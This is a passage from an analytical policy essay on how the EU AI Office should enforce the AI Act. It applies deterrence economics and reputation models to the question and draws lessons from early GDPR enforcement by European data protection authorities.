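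Braithwaite could accept most of this. Braithwaite (2015), in *Responsive Excellence*, says that a regulator must respond to its whole environment, and the original book already stressed that the best strategy depends on context, culture and history. But these concessions make the theory very hard to prove wrong and give regulators less guidance than the pyramid seemed to offer, because they are now told to start low unless circumstances suggest otherwise and to weigh everything relevant. This criticism applies more to Baldwin and Black than to Braithwaite, because they add considerations without saying which should prevail when those considerations conflict. A new agency with few staff may do better if it adopts a crude presumption and follows it.

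### Unequal treatment

Under responsive regulation, two firms can receive different penalties for the same breach because one apologised and fixed the problem while the other fought. Lawyers find this uncomfortable. It also favours firms that are good at seeming cooperative. Ayres and Braithwaite saw executives try to make a good impression on inspectors, and they treat this as a strength of the system because people who publicly promise to behave well sometimes do. A large company with a polished compliance team can make that impression more easily than a small one.

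The standard defence is that the firms chose to respond differently after the breach, and a regulator may reasonably take that into account, much as courts reduce sentences for guilty pleas. This defence holds if officials judge conduct, such as how fast the firm corrected the fault and whether it disclosed everything, and if they reliably treat similar conduct alike. The Dutch study suggests that they often won't. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves want legal limits on the maximum sanction, appeals to independent courts, and oversight by elected representatives.

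Those safeguards mostly protect firms that the regulator has treated too harshly. Courts seldom review excessive leniency, because the firm that benefits won't appeal and its competitors may never hear of it. Tripartism would address this by giving an outsider access to the regulator's file and the right to sue. Without tripartism, a regulator can reduce the problem by publishing its criteria for leniency in advance and explaining why it closed each case that ended without a penalty.

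## When does a postponed fine still deter?

In Scholz's model, the regulator punishes a firm's evasion in the next round. Under the AI Act, a fine may come many years after the breach, or never. A regulator that starts with persuasion therefore depends on firms taking a distant and uncertain penalty seriously. Whether they do depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what they believe about the regulator.

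### What a late fine is worth today

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. The number of offences depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and other influences such as what people can earn legally. A firm that cares only about the average outcome compares its gain from a breach with the expected penalty, which is the probability of a fine multiplied by its amount.

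For such a firm, a 10% chance of a €300 million fine is as bad as a 30% chance of a €100 million fine. Becker pointed out that, because catching offenders costs money, a state could save by catching very few of them and punishing those few very harshly, as English-speaking countries tended to do in the 18th and 19th centuries. The AI Office can't go far in this direction because Article 101 caps its fines. Once fines are near the cap, it can deter more only by making them more likely or imposing them sooner.

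The comparison changes if firms care about risk itself. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and that the reverse is true of those who dislike risk. It is unclear which description fits a frontier developer, so the examples below assume a developer that is indifferent to risk.

Becker's formula contains no dates, but a firm discounts a late fine just as it discounts later rounds in Scholz's model. Let *p* be the probability of the fine, *F* its amount, *T* the delay in years, *r* the yearly rate at which the firm discounts the future, and *C* what it saves by breaking the rule. The fine deters if

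*pF* / (1 + *r*)^*T* > *C*.

Suppose a frontier developer can save €50 million by skipping a safety evaluation. It expects a 10% chance of a €300 million fine in four years and discounts future costs at 10% a year. The expected fine is then equivalent to 0.1 × 300 / 1.1^4, or about €20 million today, so skipping the evaluation saves money. If the probability were 30%, the expected fine would be equivalent to about €61 million today, and the developer would do the evaluation. The table gives the present value of the expected fine, in millions of euros, for other combinations of assumptions.

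| Probability of the fine | Fine after 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 55 | 41 | 23 |
| 30% | 82 | 61 | 35 |

The probability of a fine matters more than its speed here. A four-year delay removes about a third of the threat's value, while raising the probability from 10% to 30% triples it. At 10%, the developer evades however quickly the fine comes. At higher probabilities, delay can change the developer's decision. At 20%, for example, it complies if it expects the fine within a year but evades if it expects to wait four years. The ten-year column shows the longest the Commission can take under the Act, excluding time in court, and at that delay even a 30% chance of a fine does not deter the developer.

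These results are sensitive to the discount rate. At the 20% cost of capital that Scholz used, a 30% chance of a fine in four years is worth only €43 million, so evasion is profitable again. A developer that thinks a few months' lead will decide its place in the market may discount the future even more steeply. Growth could offset some of this discounting, because the cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If that means the year before the decision, as in EU competition law, a developer growing by 50% a year would face a cap five times as high after four years. But this raises only the maximum fine, and the Commission may set fines well below it.

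The probability of a fine also depends on several steps. If the AI Office has a 50% chance of discovering the skipped evaluation, a 50% chance of then pursuing the case and an 80% chance of then winning in court, the overall probability is 20%. The developer can roughly estimate the chances of discovery and of a loss in court from its own knowledge, but the chance that the regulator will pursue the case is much harder to estimate when the regulator is new.

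### What developers learn from silence

Suppose a developer thinks a new regulator is equally likely to be tough or soft. Somebody in the industry is visibly breaking the rules. A tough regulator has a 40% chance of fining someone within a year, and a soft one never fines. These numbers are again only illustrative. If a year passes without a fine, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability that the regulator is tough as

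(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

After one silent year, the developer's belief that it faces a tough regulator has dropped from 50% to 37.5%. It falls to about 26% after a second silent year and about 18% after a third.

This lowers the expected penalty over time. The developer sees a 20% chance of a fine in the coming year at the start (half of 40%), and a 15% chance after a year without enforcement. If the Commission never punishes a breach it has left alone for a year, the expected penalty from a €300 million fine is €55 million at the start and €41 million a year later. A developer that could save €50 million by not complying would therefore comply at first and then stop, although the law and the maximum fine have not changed.

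The grace year did not have this effect. Neither a tough nor a soft regulator could have fined anyone before 2 August 2026, so both were certain to issue no fines. The formula becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), which is still 50%. A developer that read the absence of fines in that year as weakness was wrong. Since the powers began, any absence of fines has been at least partly the regulator's choice, so developers can learn from it.

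Developers learn slowly at first whether the regulator is tough. If a tough regulator's 40% chance of issuing a fine were spread evenly over the year, four months without one would lower their belief that it is tough only from 50% to about 46%. The real drop is probably smaller, because no regulator can investigate, send preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply in a few weeks. The lack of a fine is evidence only to the extent that a tough regulator would have issued one by then. A regulator can therefore protect its reputation for a while by announcing when it expects to finish its first cases, but missing that date will count heavily against it.

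Developers also learn nothing from an absence of fines when everyone complies, because there is nothing to fine. And if the regulator works in private, outsiders can't distinguish an idle agency from one that has sent out a dozen formal requests. The firms that received those requests can, so developers may hold quite different views of the regulator.

### Why a reluctant regulator may still punish

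In that example, a single fine shows that the regulator is tough, because a soft regulator never imposes one. But a real regulator that dislikes litigation might fine someone just to look tough. Economists worked out when this makes sense by studying monopolists.

A chain store faces a series of competitors, one town after another. It can start a price war against each one, which costs it money, or share the market. Reinhard Selten pointed out in 1978 that threatening price wars shouldn't work if everyone knows the store's costs and the number of towns. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. A price war in the town before cannot change that, so the store will share there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. By the same argument, firms tempted to break a rule should not fear a regulator that is worse off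 when it punishes them.

This conclusion depends on firms being certain what kind of regulator they face. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assumed that competitors see a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. Even a store that hates price wars will then fight early on, because sharing a single market would reveal its preferences and encourage all the other competitors to enter.

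Let a firm's payoff be 0 if it complies, *b* if it breaks the rule unpunished, and *b* − 1 if the regulator punishes it, with *b* between 0 and 1. If *n* such decisions remain, counting this one, the firm complies whenever it thinks the probability that the regulator is tough is above *b*^*n*. If *b* is one half, a 10% chance of a tough regulator is enough to make the firm comply when at least four decisions remain. With ten remaining, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

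In the same issue of the journal, Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same result by starting from a different doubt, that the store might be following a fixed rule such as "always fight". They also calculated how often anyone would test a store that always fights. To apply this to a regulator, suppose every firm gets 0 if it breaches and is punished, 1 if it breaches and goes unpunished, and at least 0.75 if it complies. If firms see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the regulator punishes automatically, at most four will ever test a regulator that does, however many firms there are. At one in a million, the limit is nine. A regulator with a credible threat therefore rarely has to carry it out, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite claimed for the benign big gun. But in these models the threat becomes credible because the regulator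 would punish the first firm to test it.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a store that shares one market with a new competitor loses this kind of reputation for good. They admit that their assumptions favor this result, and suggest that reputation is powerful because it is so easily lost. A real regulator probably loses its reputation more gradually, since outsiders often can't tell whether it has let a breach go or is still investigating.

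The AI Office can benefit from a tough reputation even though it supervises only a handful of frontier developers. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is more valuable the more often its owner can use it, and in Kreps and Wilson's basic model, one competitor with many chances to enter is equivalent to many competitors with one chance each. Each frontier developer releases models repeatedly and has continuing duties for all of them, so there are many occasions when the reputation would be useful.

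Large firms that deal with the regulator repeatedly create a different problem, because they have reputations to protect too. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a game in which the store doesn't know whether its one repeat competitor is stubborn. As in a game of chicken, each side keeps fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give up first. An opponent that plays only once has little reason to fight hard. A small company with a single European product will probably settle, but a frontier developer may litigate a modest fine for years to show regulators around the world that it doesn't give in. The AI Office's first case could therefore be expensive even if the breach is minor.

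### How far one fine reaches

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) looked for reputation effects among American water pollution regulators. They used nearly 33,000 monthly readings from 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 23 jurisdictions, covering 1990 to 1996, to estimate how the chance of a violation changed after a fine. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so breaches showed up in the data whether or not an inspector had visited.

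One additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. This is general deterrence, in which firms learn from penalties on others. A study of punished firms alone would therefore miss most of a fine's effect. Making a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only roughly another 1%. An extra inspection deterred violations much less than an extra fine.

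The fall started from a low base, with a little over 2% of mills in breach in an average month. Regulators don't fine mills at random, so Shimshack and Ward controlled for lasting differences between states and mills, and for inspectors' habit of visiting suspect mills more often. Some of the drop could still reflect a wider crackdown that included the fine, or a return to normal after a bad year.

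There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about a fine on a rival within a day, but they might not draw the same lesson as the mills did. A mill manager could compare a neighbour's discharge with the limit in a permit and see that their own mill could be fined too. A rule against inadequate risk assessment is much vaguer, so competitors of a fined developer may decide that their own assessments are better. The regulator can reduce this problem by explaining in detail what the developer did wrong. The effect on the mills also faded quickly, which is a reason not to rely on one exemplary case.

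### Closer scrutiny for past offenders

Most of the mills complied most of the time, although regulators punished few of the violations they detected. *Regulatory dealing*, by Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman, describes this as a general puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency rarely pursues violators, and those it pursues can expect penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms still comply much of the time.

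The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator puts firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between the groups according to what inspectors find. Suppose compliance costs a firm €10 million a year. In the ordinary group, the regulator inspects the firm in 20% of years and, if it finds a breach, only moves the firm to a watch list. On the watch list, it inspects in 50% of years and fines the firm €15 million for any breach it finds. A clean inspection returns the firm to the ordinary group.

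The expected fine on the watch list is €7.5 million a year, which is less than the cost of complying, so a firm looking only one year ahead would never comply. But a firm that always evades stays on the list forever, which costs it €75 million in total if it values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Complying while on the list and evading whenever it is off costs about €38 million. The firm therefore complies in roughly two years out of seven, although no fine it faces would be enough by itself. Harrington called this "enforcement leverage", because the prospect of lighter treatment makes the fine a stronger deterrent.

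Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold without those assumptions. Heyes and Rickman explain the same facts differently: the EPA may tolerate breaches in some areas in return for better compliance in others. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play Harrington's game in a laboratory and found that the players' behaviour changed less sharply between the two groups than the model predicts.

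Better evidence that escalation works comes from real polluters. Under American air pollution law, the EPA labels repeat offenders "high priority violators", which exposes them to closer scrutiny and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modeled when plants invest in cleaner equipment and fitted the model to enforcement data, covering 107,705 plants according to Figueiredo's summary of the study. They simulated a regulator that doesn't escalate. If it collected the same amount in fines, pollution damage would be 164% higher. To keep damage at its old level, it would have to raise fines by 519%.

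These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on it correctly predicting how plants would behave under a policy nobody tried. The setting also suits escalation unusually well. A regulator with tens of thousands of plants can't study each one, but it can easily use records of past breaches to find those that need attention. The AI Office can examine every frontier developer individually, so it has less to gain from sorting them. It would still save effort by reserving most model evaluations for developers with a bad record.

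The AI Office already has something like a watch list, since developers that don't sign the Code of Practice can expect more requests for information. But that list depends on whether a developer has signed. In Harrington's model, the regulator has leverage because a firm can get off the list by complying and fears being put back on it if it stops. Firms in good standing still break the rule in this model, and the regulator accepts this because it lacks the resources to stop them. That may be tolerable for fuel records or routine paperwork but, as with tit-for-tat, not for systemic risks, where a single breach could be disastrous.

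### Warnings from a regulator with few staff

A warning can preserve deterrence, even though it lets a firm's first breach go unpunished. Nyborg and Telle (2003) give one reason in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*. Prosecution is expensive, so a regulator with a limited budget can credibly threaten harsh penalties only when few firms are breaking the rules.

Suppose ten firms can each save €50 million by breaking a rule, and the regulator can bring only one case, which quickly leads to a €200 million fine. A firm that expects the others to comply will comply too, because it would be certain to be fined if it broke the rule alone. But if five firms break the rule, each has a one-in-five chance of being fined, and the expected fine of €40 million is less than the €50 million saved. The same law and enforcement budget can therefore lead to either full compliance or none.

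Firms also break rules by accident. If four of the ten do so, a fifth does better by breaking the rule too, and then so do the rest. A regulator that tries to prosecute every violation can lose control this way. If it first sends warnings and prosecutes only firms that keep breaking the rule, the four correct their mistakes and the regulator can save its one prosecution for a deliberate offender. Nyborg and Telle conclude that warnings make an accidental collapse of compliance much less likely.

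This argument partly fits the AI Office. The duties are new, so honest mistakes are likely, and one contested case against a very large company could occupy much of a small team. But the argument assumes that firms correct their breaches after a warning and that little harm occurs before then. Both assumptions hold for a missing training summary. But a developer that deliberately skips an evaluation, releases the model and does the evaluation only when someone complains has already gained what it wanted. If the regulator lets every firm off with a warning for its first breach, developers like this will plan to take advantage of it.

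Rousseau (2009), in *The use of warnings in the presence of errors*, modelled an agency that measures emissions imperfectly and so punishes some innocent firms. If the agency can only issue fines, firms that can cut emissions cheaply cut them further than the law requires, to be safe. Warnings reduce this overcompliance and the number of wrongful prosecutions, but more real violators go unpunished, and firms with middling costs comply less than they should. Rousseau finds that when the errors are small, society does better with warnings and fines than with fines alone.

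It is hard to say how far this carries over. Nobody can yet measure systemic risk as accurately as a chemical in a river, so the AI Office's errors may not be small. Rousseau also treats overcompliance as waste, but some extra caution from developers may be worth having if the harm is a large-scale cyberattack, which weakens this case for warnings. The case is stronger for the documentation and copyright duties, where excess effort has less benefit.

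Field evidence on warnings is thin. Eckert (2004), in *Inspections, warnings, and compliance*, studied petroleum storage sites in Manitoba, Canada, between 1983 and 1998. The province almost never went further than a warning, which was its response to 97% of violations of the inventory rules, according to Eckert's thesis, *Essays on the implementation of environmental regulations in Canada*. Inspections still deterred later violations, but only slightly. Because nearly every offender was treated the same way, we can't tell from the study how much better fines would have worked. The study does suggest that inspections and warnings have some effect even when prosecution is rare, at least on small sites with a simple routine duty.

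Shimshack and Ward's findings are less encouraging. The mills they studied received formal notices of noncompliance and administrative orders as well as fines, but the notices and orders had no detectable effect on compliance. Earlier studies had found that inspections improved compliance at paper mills and that non-monetary enforcement improved it in the steel industry, but those studies left out fines. Perhaps the milder measures worked only where firms expected fines to follow. If so, a warning from a regulator that has never fined anyone would have very little effect unless firms had some other reason to expect a fine.

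### When a small fine becomes a price

A new regulator might try to establish its credibility with a small first fine. The best-known evidence against this approach comes from a day-care experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They followed ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

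Late arrivals roughly doubled at the six centres and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine in the 17th week. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. Or parents may have learned from the fine, the first penalty they faced, that the centre was mild and would do nothing worse, which is a reputation effect in reverse.

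*Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, applies the idea to firms, though a company's decision about safety spending is very different from a parent's embarrassment in front of a teacher. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a wish to obey the law in many executives, and research cited in the study suggests that monetary incentives, particularly small ones, can weaken it. The study also cites cases in which explicit threats and coercive inspectors reduced environmental compliance. This is not a general rule, because fines at the paper mills were clearly associated with fewer violations.

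A small fine on a very large developer is a problem more because it shows how little a breach costs than because it might make the developer feel less obliged to comply. If skipping an evaluation saves €50 million and the regulator fines the developer €15 million, the breach is profitable even when the fine is immediate and certain. Other developers learn that the regulator will act, but also roughly how much it will fine them. A low first fine does less damage if the regulator explains in its decision why the fine was low, for example because the developer disclosed the breach and quickly corrected it, and states that the fine for the same conduct will be much higher next time.

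## How did data protection authorities begin enforcing the GDPR?

On 25 May 2018, data protection authorities across the EU gained the power to impose large fines under a single new law. Companies had already had two years to prepare. Some authorities issued their first fines within months, while France promised to be lenient at first about new duties. Ireland, which supervises most of the large American technology companies in Europe, took more than two and a half years to fine one of them.

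Early GDPR enforcement is the closest precedent for the AI Office, but it is easy to misread because some authorities were waiting on purpose while others couldn't work any faster, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

### What the authorities said they would do

France's authority, the CNIL, said it would keep checking strictly for breaches of principles the GDPR had carried over from earlier law, such as keeping data secure and not holding it for too long, according to Fieldfisher's *CNIL issues guidelines to companies for GDPR compliance*. For new duties, including impact assessments for risky uses of data and people's right to move their data to another service, inspections in the first months would mainly help companies learn. A company that acted in good faith, had begun a compliance programme and cooperated would not normally face a penalty over these new duties. Password Protected's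 *France Pragmatism and Flexibility for the GDPR Implementation* (2018) adds that this tolerance covered only 2018.

The CNIL more or less kept to that date. In April 2019, its *Rapport d'activité 2018 et enjeux 2019* (2019) called 2018 a year of transition and announced that the CNIL would now fully check compliance with the new duties and punish breaches where necessary. The CNIL also planned to expand its guidance, even as the leniency ended.

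The United Kingdom, then still an EU member, tried to reassure businesses. Elizabeth Denham, head of the British data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called fines "a last resort" in *GDPR*, a blog post from August 2017. The ICO had closed 17,300 cases the previous year and issued fines in only 16 of them. The UK Government's *Factsheet 5 Information Commissioner* (2018) also called fines "a last resort". But Denham also warned, according to TechCentral.ie's *UK ICO dispels GDPR myths*, that organisations which broke the law persistently, deliberately or negligently would face hefty fines.

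The ICO's *Regulatory Action Policy* closely resembles an enforcement pyramid. The ICO would begin with observation and advice, use stronger powers as problems became more frequent or severe, and give credit to organisations that reported their own breaches. It could still use its strongest powers immediately if the public needed protection from harm. Unlike in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, enforcement under the policy depends at least as much on the seriousness of the breach as on the firm's response.

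Under Austria's *Datenschutz-Deregulierungs-Gesetz 2018* (Nationalrat, 2018), which took effect on the same day as the GDPR, the data protection authority is to apply fines proportionately and, particularly for first breaches, to use its corrective powers, "especially" warnings. The law also bars fines on public bodies. The section on warnings caused an outcry in the press, which a lawyer writing in Der Standard (2018) thought unjustified because the GDPR already requires proportionate penalties and lists warnings among an authority's powers.

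Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, had opened more than 110 penalty proceedings since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, according to its *Newsletter DSB 4/18* (2018). In September 2018 it fined a betting shop €4,800 because its security camera filmed the public pavement.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission gave large companies no period of leniency. Irish law requires the Commission to try to settle individual complaints amicably if that seems likely to work. But the Commission opened formal inquiries into the big platforms early, including one into WhatsApp in December 2018 and one into Twitter in January 2019, and those inquiries went on for years.

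### A small fine in Germany and a large one in France

In July 2018, hackers stole the data of about 330,000 users of Knuddels, a German chat site, and published it in early September. On 8 September Knuddels reported the breach to the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, one of Germany's 16 states. The company also disclosed that it had been storing passwords in plain text, which made the theft much worse. On 21 November the authority fined Knuddels €20,000.

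The company had knowingly broken its duty to keep data secure. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2018) explained that the fine was low because the company had told its users promptly, been open about its failings and rebuilt much of its security within weeks. The authority also took into account the money the company was spending on these improvements, which brought its total cost to six figures. Stefan Brink, the head of the authority, said he did not want to compete with other regulators to impose the highest fine.

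The fine was very small compared with the €10 million the authority could have imposed for this breach under the GDPR. But the authority published its reasons, which described conduct that other companies could copy. A company reading the decision would learn that confessing early and fully reduces the fine, which is useful to a regulator that depends on firms to report breaches. It would also learn that storing passwords in plain text might cost only six cents per user, although a company that did so after the decision could not count on the same discount.

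Two campaign groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, complained about Google to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, within days of the GDPR taking effect. On 21 January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million, the largest GDPR fine up to then, as Soulier Avocats' *Investigations and sanctions* notes. The CNIL found that Google had scattered information about its use of personal data over several documents, and that users had not validly consented to personalised advertising, partly because Google had pre-ticked the box. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

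The CNIL imposed this fine three weeks after its year of tolerance ended. That tolerance had not covered the rules on consent and transparency, which predated the GDPR and which the CNIL had said it would enforce strictly from the start. Google had no main establishment in the EU during the investigation, so there was no lead authority and the CNIL could decide the case alone. It consulted other authorities about the complaints, although it did not have to. On 22 January, the day after the fine, Google's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, as Google had announced the month before, so later complaints of this kind would normally go to the Irish authority.

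### How two British fines shrank

The ICO's first big cases concerned stolen customer data. Hackers had accessed the details of more than 400,000 British Airways customers and, according to Decision Marketing's *BA ‘humiliates’ ICO by slashing £183m fine to £20m*, 339 million guest records worldwide from the hotel chain Marriott. On 8 July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.39 million, about 1.5% of the airline's worldwide turnover according to Orrick's *Exemplary and Record-Breaking* (2020). A day later it announced a proposed fine of £99.2 million for Marriott. Both companies said they would contest the fines.

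The ICO put off its final decision on British Airways four times. In October 2020 it fined the airline £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million. The ICO mentioned the airline's arguments and the economic effects of Covid-19 in its public statement (Rappler, 2020). Hunton Privacy Blog's *ICO Fines Marriott International £18.4 Million for Security Breach* (2020) breaks the reduction in Marriott's fine into steps, and the ICO's penalty notice for British Airways has the same structure.

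| | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in July 2019 | £183.4 million | £99.2 million |
| After the companies' objections | £30 million | £28 million |
| After credit for cooperation and repairs | £24 million | £22.4 million |
| After an allowance for Covid-19 | £20 million | £18.4 million |

The pandemic therefore accounts for only £4 million of each reduction. Cooperation accounts for £6 million for the airline and £5.6 million for the hotel chain. The ICO removed nearly all the rest before applying these discounts, when it changed how it calculated the fines. Faegre Drinker's *Marriott Cyberattack Fine Reduced as ICO Shifts Penalty Policy* (2020) links the reduction to this change. The ICO had first used an unpublished internal formula based on turnover, but stopped relying on it after the companies objected.

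A cut of 89% suggests that the ICO announced a figure before it knew how to defend one, although a regulator should be willing to lower a proposed fine after hearing the company. The airline's owner seems to have expected a large cut, since it set aside €22 million for the fine in accounts published two months before the decision. The final fines were still far above the £500,000 maximum under the previous British law, and the ICO might have looked tough if it had announced those figures first, but the trade press wrote about its humiliation instead.

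John Baines, a British data protection specialist, contrasted the ICO's handful of very large proposed fines with the many small ones that other European authorities were imposing for minor breaches. The ICO had chosen to save its fining power for serious cases, so it had little practice using it when they came.

### Twitter and WhatsApp

Ireland's first GDPR fine against a large technology company was against Twitter, for reporting a data breach late. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private posts public. Companies must normally report such a breach within 72 hours of learning of it. Twitter notified the Irish authority on 8 January 2019, and the authority opened an inquiry two weeks later.

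In May 2020 the Irish authority sent its counterparts in other countries a draft decision proposing to fine Twitter between €135,000 and €275,000. Several of them objected, and Germany's authorities wanted a fine in the millions. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities. In November 2020 the Board told Ireland to raise the fine because the proposed amount was too low to deter anyone. It rejected most of the other objections. Some authorities wanted to add infringements, but the inquiry had not gathered the facts needed to prove them. In December 2020 Ireland announced a fine of €450,000, a little over 0.01% of Twitter's annual turnover.

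Twitter and Knuddels both reported their own breaches. Knuddels received its fine 74 days later, and Twitter received one after 23 months. Twitter's case took longer partly because Twitter disputed when the 72-hour reporting period had begun, while Knuddels admitted fault. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, which fined Knuddels, could also decide by itself.

Ireland investigated whether WhatsApp had properly told people what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. The inquiry also covered people who had never used WhatsApp but whose phone numbers were in a user's address book. Two years after opening the inquiry, Ireland circulated a draft decision with a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, and eight authorities objected.

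The Board decided the dispute in July 2021. It found further infringements and cut the time WhatsApp had to correct its notices from six months to three. It also told Ireland to consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group when judging whether the fine was large enough, and to count every infringement towards the total, not only the most serious one. In September 2021 Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

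### Why the big cases were slow

Under the GDPR, one authority leads each cross-border case, usually the one in the country where the company has its EU headquarters. It investigates, then sends a draft decision to the authority in every other country whose residents are affected. Those authorities have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority then issues the final decision. This process was meant to give companies a single regulator and to prevent the 28 member states from reaching different conclusions.

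Because so many technology companies have their headquarters in Dublin, much of Europe's enforcement depended on Ireland's mid-sized data protection authority. France's authority, the CNIL, counted itself as the lead authority in 40 cross-border cases in 2018 and as an affected authority in 609 others, where it could comment and object but not decide.

Disputes between authorities account for less than half of the delay. They took about eight of the 33 months in the WhatsApp case and about seven of the 23 in the Twitter case, and the Irish investigations took the rest. Other authorities may still have slowed those investigations indirectly, since a lead authority that expects eight others to challenge its draft has reason to be thorough.

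National procedure probably mattered more. The GDPR harmonised companies' duties but left each country to apply its own rules for investigations. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* says these differences hindered the lead-authority system. In the Irish inquiries, officials investigated and wrote a report, and the commissioner then made the decision. The company commented on drafts at both stages. This process protects the company's right to be heard but takes a long time.

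Courts also blocked some fines on procedural grounds. In October 2019 Austria's authority fined the national postal service €18 million for working out which political parties its customers were likely to favour and selling the results. A court annulled the fine the next year because the authority had not attributed the breach to a particular person in the company, as Austrian law required. A Berlin court stopped a €14.5 million case against the property company Deutsche Wohnen for a similar reason. In December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply, the Court of Justice ruled in the Berlin case that national law cannot impose this requirement, but that an authority must show intent or negligence.

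Elsewhere, courts agreed that companies had broken the rules but found the fines too high. In 2020, a court in Bonn reduced a fine on the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000. Companies saw that an appeal could reduce a fine, and an authority that expects an appeal has to spend longer preparing each decision.

Almost all data protection authorities were short of staff. The Datenschutzbehörde reported that it had the equivalent of 33.9 full-time employees in 2019 and had received no new senior posts that year, although complaints had multiplied since the GDPR began. The European Commission's 2020 review found that authorities' combined staff had grown by 42% between 2016 and 2019, but their workload had grown too. In France, complaints rose by 32% in a single year, and authorities everywhere also had to handle breach reports and cross-border cases.

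### Telling patience from incapacity

In the early GDPR years, only some data protection authorities were lenient in the sense that they could have done more and decided against it. Most accounts still describe those years as lenient. WSGR Data Advisor's *CNIL Announces Stricter Enforcement* (2019), for example, says that most EU authorities took a somewhat lenient approach at first.

The CNIL's leniency in France was clearly deliberate. The regulator announced it before the law applied, limited it to certain duties, stated the conditions and later ended it. French companies still had little reason to think the CNIL was inactive. In 2018 it carried out 310 inspections, sent 49 formal notices ordering organisations to comply, and imposed ten fines, though the fines were for conduct under the earlier law, which had a much lower maximum. It later closed all 49 notices. The CNIL says its intervention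 alone was enough to bring organisations into line in the vast majority of cases, but this is its own assessment.

Ireland's delays look more like a lack of capacity than a choice to give companies time, since it opened formal inquiries into them in the first year. The low fines it proposed are harder to explain this way, because proposing higher ones would have taken no more work. Critics suspected Ireland of going easy on companies that matter to its economy, and the low fines are better evidence of that than the delays. They don't prove it, because there was no agreed way to calculate a GDPR fine, and the British authority had just made the opposite mistake of proposing fines that were too high.

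Austria's data protection authority opened penalty proceedings and imposed an €18 million fine despite the preference for warnings in the country's 2018 law. This suggests that limited staff and procedural requirements restrained the authority more than that preference did.

France had announced when its leniency would end. Where an authority had made no such announcement, companies could not easily tell whether a year without fines meant it was reluctant to impose them or just slow.

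### From 785 fines to billions of euros

Authorities in 11 countries imposed about €56 million in fines in the GDPR's first nine months, according to the European Data Protection Board, and €50 million of that was Google's fine. In its 2020 review, the European Commission counted roughly 275,000 complaints and 785 fines up to the end of November 2019, or about one fine for every 350 complaints. Many complaints are unfounded or settled quickly, so this ratio doesn't measure how many offenders went unpunished.

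A few large cases account for most of the total value of fines. According to the CNIL's *Bilan d’activité 2019*, France imposed seven fines in 2019 totalling €51.37 million, so the six that did not involve Google came to €1.37 million. The CNIL also issued two reprimands and two warnings. The Knuddels fine, which seemed tiny in 2018, is larger than about two-thirds of the fines in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's database. The tracker's *Knuddels.de* page ranks it 1,024th of 3,051.

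Very large fines became common only from 2021. These are the largest up to the end of 2025.

| Company | Authority | Date | Fine | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland | May 2023 | €1,200 million | Sending data to the United States |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | July 2021 | €746 million | Targeted advertising |
| TikTok | Ireland | May 2025 | €530 million | Sending data to China |
| Instagram | Ireland | September 2022 | €405 million | Children's data |
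| Facebook and Instagram | Ireland | January 2023 | €390 million | Legal basis for personalised advertising |
| TikTok | Ireland | September 2023 | €345 million | Children's data |
| LinkedIn | Ireland | October 2024 | €310 million | Targeted advertising |
| Uber | Netherlands | August 2024 | €290 million | Sending drivers' data to the United States |

Ireland imposed six of these eight fines, but other authorities deserve some of the credit, so the count is only partial evidence against the charge that Ireland was soft. In the €1.2 billion case against Meta, Ireland had proposed ordering the company to stop the transfers without fining it, and the Board told Ireland to add a fine.

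In its second review, in 2024, the Commission counted more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, of which Ireland had imposed €2.8 billion. The Enforcement Tracker lists fewer fines because authorities don't publish all of them. The law firm DLA Piper put the total at about €7.1 billion in January 2026.

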